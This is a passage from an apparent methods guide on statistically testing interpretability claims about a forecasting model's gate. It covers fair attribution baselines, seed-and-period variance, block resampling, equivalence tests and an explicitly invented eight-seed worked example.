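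Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that the expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores. A method can therefore do well on Soft-NS just by giving high scores to everything. They found this on IMDB film reviews with a Llama model:

| Source of the scores | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
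| Value Zeroing, which blanks out value vectors | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat attention by a wide margin, although they contain no information about the model.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same average share of words. For example, with α = 0.5, scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which raises their mean from 0.42 to 0.6. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and summarise the results as the area under a curve. On IMDB, attention beat random scores on the corrected Soft-NS in both models tested, by 0.603 to 0.551 and by 0.495 to 0.401. Its advantage on the corrected Soft-NC was doubtful. Attention was ahead in seven of the ten comparisons, but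 its average over five datasets was 0.768 against 0.779 for random scores in one model, and 0.507 against 0.499 in the other.

The same mistake is possible with gates and attention weights. Masking the three largest attention weights might remove 70% of the total weight, while masking three random ones might remove only 5%. A fair control would remove about as much weight from other positions.

Huang and Chan also distinguish two versions of the test. In one, the model recomputes its attention after words are removed. In the other, attention stays fixed at its values for the full text, so the removal acts mainly through the content of the missing words. An analyst who deletes an input from a gated model can likewise recompute the gate or hold it fixed, and comparing the results shows how much of the effect passes through the gate.

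### Seeds and periods in one table

The last step is to repeat the tests with several seeds and held-out periods. This gives a table with a row for each seed, a column for each period and one result in each cell. With S seeds and P periods, the uncertainty of the overall average is

variance = (seed variance)/S + (period variance)/P + (remaining variance)/(S × P)

Adding seeds shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle one. Eight models trained on the same three years were all fitted to the same heatwaves and promotions, so their agreement adds almost no evidence about demand for water.

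Neighbouring dates are not independent either. If each day's effect has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous day's, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each extra day between them, the average over 365 days is only as precise as one over about 19 independent days (365 × 0.1/1.9). An analyst who wants a confidence interval should therefore resample blocks of time longer than a typical regime, not single days. Each round draws S seeds and P blocks with replacement and averages the cells for every pairing of a drawn seed with a drawn block. The 95% confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages from several thousand rounds.

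Kholodniak and Prokhorov (2026), in *Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies*, trained LSTMs and GRUs, two kinds of recurrent network whose gates control how long the network retains information. In 13 of their training conditions, some seeds learned the task and others did not. After only 100 training updates, they measured how quickly the network's sensitivity to an input faded with the input's age, and asked whether this predicted which seeds would learn.

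With five seeds per condition, the measurement looked promising. Among pairs of one successful and one failed run, the successful run had the slower fade in 73.5% of cases, against 50% by chance. Kholodniak and Prokhorov then wrote down a test and ran it on 15 new seeds per condition. The figure dropped to 61.3%, and its 95% interval depended on what they resampled:

| Resampled | 95% interval |
|---|---|
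| Conditions, as planned | 51.5–69.8% |
| Seeds | 48.2–74.4% |
| Conditions and seeds | 40.9–77.9% |

The planned interval excludes 50%, so the prediction passed the planned test, but the other two intervals include 50%. For a given task, length and type of network, the seed fixes the initial parameters and the training data in every condition. Runs that share a seed are therefore not independent, and one lucky seed can produce successes in several conditions. Writing down a test in advance prevents researchers from choosing a convenient analysis afterwards, but it does not correct a plan that omits a source of random variation.

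*Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) reports a similar case. Averaging five seeds and resampling only the households gave an effect of 0.0037, with an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075. Resampling the seeds as well widened the interval to between −0.0031 and 0.0128, and the paper reports no effect. Agreement in sign among five seeds is also not significant by itself, because the two-sided probability that all five agree by chance is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.0625.

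Resampling understates the variance of an average, most when there are few seeds or periods. For n values, it gives (n − 1)/n of the correct variance, which is a fifth too little for five years. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated comparisons between two training methods. When differences between seeds were large and the analysis ignored seeds, 95% intervals contained the true difference between methods only about 53% of the time, however many runs there were. Resampling seeds as well as test items raised this to 83.5% with two runs per method, and to 94 or 95% with five to eight.

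### Unread seeds and unread text

Analysts who look at results as they arrive tend to adjust their interpretation to the seeds they have seen. To guard against this, Li and Sreedhar named three replication seeds, 1042 to 1044, before training with them. They trained these models in the same way as the rest, but as of their June 2026 paper they had not evaluated them or plotted their results. The models are reserved for testing predictions already on record. Such a test shows whether an interpretation holds across random seeds. A sealed holdout is still needed to test whether it holds over time, because models from new seeds learn from the same text, and a holdout can't replace the new seeds either.

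Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested explanations on text that was not used to write them. They studied single parameters, but their method also applies to gates. A language model wrote a short rule for when a parameter matters, based on the passages where removing it changed the predictions most. The researchers then removed the parameter everywhere except where the rule applied and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned, much as in the 83% calculation above. They also tried keeping the parameter only where the rule did not apply, which should recover little. They disqualified any rule that applied to more than half of all positions, because a rule that always applied would recover all the lost accuracy.

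The table gives the percentage of parameters whose rule passed. To pass in the last column, a rule's average score over ten further pieces of text must be good and reliably better than a baseline.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new piece of text | Ten new pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of computer code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
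| Ordinary model of simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

In a sparse model, training has forced most parameters to zero. For the code model, testing on one new text hardly changed the result, while testing on ten cut it by more than half. Testing on a single held-out period may likewise overstate how well a rule about a gate holds. In Pythia-70m, nearly all the rules that looked good failed the strictest test, and scoring them only on the original text would have given no sign of this.

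### An invented example with eight seeds and five years

Suppose the analyst trains the bottled-water model with eight different random seeds on the first three years of sales, freezes the resulting models and runs them on years four to eight. The results here are invented.

The rank correlation between the gate and volatility reaches the predicted 0.5 in 34 of the 40 cells. Five of the six exceptions are in year six, when sales were steady. For every seed, the correlation reaches 0.5 in at least four of the five years.

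The analyst then fixes each gate at its mean for the year. The table shows the percentage change in forecast error, with positive numbers meaning worse forecasts.

| Seed | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
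| 5 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 7 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average change is 0.2%. An analyst who treated the 40 cells as independent would get a standard error of 0.59/√40, or 0.09, and a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.39, and so would report a small but significant effect.

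But the rows clearly differ. Seeds 2 and 7 are negative in every year, and seeds 3, 6 and 8 are positive in every year. The eight seed averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, so their standard error is 0.5/√8, or 0.18. With eight seeds the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.36, and the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.6. The yearly averages have a standard deviation of 0.3, and including them gives

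standard error = √(0.5²/8 + 0.3²/5) = 0.22

This sum includes the remaining variation twice, but correcting for that changes the result only in the third decimal place. The multiplier is now about 2.20, and the 95% interval is −0.3 to 0.7. The data do not show that the gate's variation helps accuracy.

A non-significant result is not evidence of no difference, so a useful effect may still exist. Knopov and Shvai address this with an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole 90% interval lies within a margin chosen beforehand. Here the interval is −0.2 to 0.6, which is inside the chosen margin of 1%. The analyst may therefore say that, averaged over models like these, the gate's variation has no important effect on accuracy. With a margin of 0.5%, the test would have been inconclusive.

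Small experiments often cannot show whether two methods perform equivalently. In one comparison that Knopov and Shvai reanalysed, two training methods differed by less than 0.006 in AUROC, within the equivalence margin of 0.01. With two runs of each method, the chance of demonstrating equivalence was about 3%. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs of each, even if the methods were exactly equal.

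The tests give different results for the four claims in the analyst's sentence. The pattern claim holds, although year six shows that the pattern depends on some volatility. The part of the design claim that concerns the pattern also holds, since all eight seeds learned it, though up to 31% of future runs could still lack it at the 95% confidence level.

Testing the effect claim also requires measuring accuracy, because forecasts can change without becoming more or less accurate. Suppose the recent and seasonal forecasts are usually only about 5 cases apart, so fixing the gate moves the forecasts in volatile weeks by about 2 cases in 130. The gate then changes the forecasts, but hardly enough for a planner to notice.

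The world claim remains untested, and a test of it would have only five years of evidence, however many seeds there were.

Seed 6 had the largest effect of the eight. Its error rose in every year, by an average of 0.9%, and an interval based on its five years alone runs from 0.2% to 1.6%. If the chain had already chosen that model for use, this would be fair evidence that its gate helps. But if the analyst picks it because its effect is the largest, the interval has to allow for that choice, and it then includes zero.

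### From results to permitted claims

For the bottled-water gate, these are the strongest claims that each result would support:

| Result on held-out data | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| The gate hardly varies | The model uses a nearly constant blend |
| The gate follows volatility, but no better than in the nulls | The pattern may come from the design, the inputs or coincidence |
| The gate follows volatility better than in the nulls | g is higher when sales are volatile |
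| Fixing the gate gives a wide interval that includes zero and extends beyond the margin | The pattern holds, and its effect is unknown |
| Fixing the gate gives an interval entirely inside the margin | The gate's variation has no important effect on whatever the analyst measured, such as accuracy |
| Fixing the gate changes the forecasts, and the stated rule does not restore them | The gate matters, but the rule does not explain why |
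| Fixing the gate changes the forecasts, and the stated rule restores most of them | This model relies more on recent sales when sales are volatile |
| The same holds for nearly all of many seeds | Models of this design, trained on these data, usually learn the rule |
| A simpler model is equally accurate | The task does not require the gate, although this model may still use it |
| Recent sales forecast better than the season on volatile days in most held-out years | Recent sales were the better guide on such days in those years |
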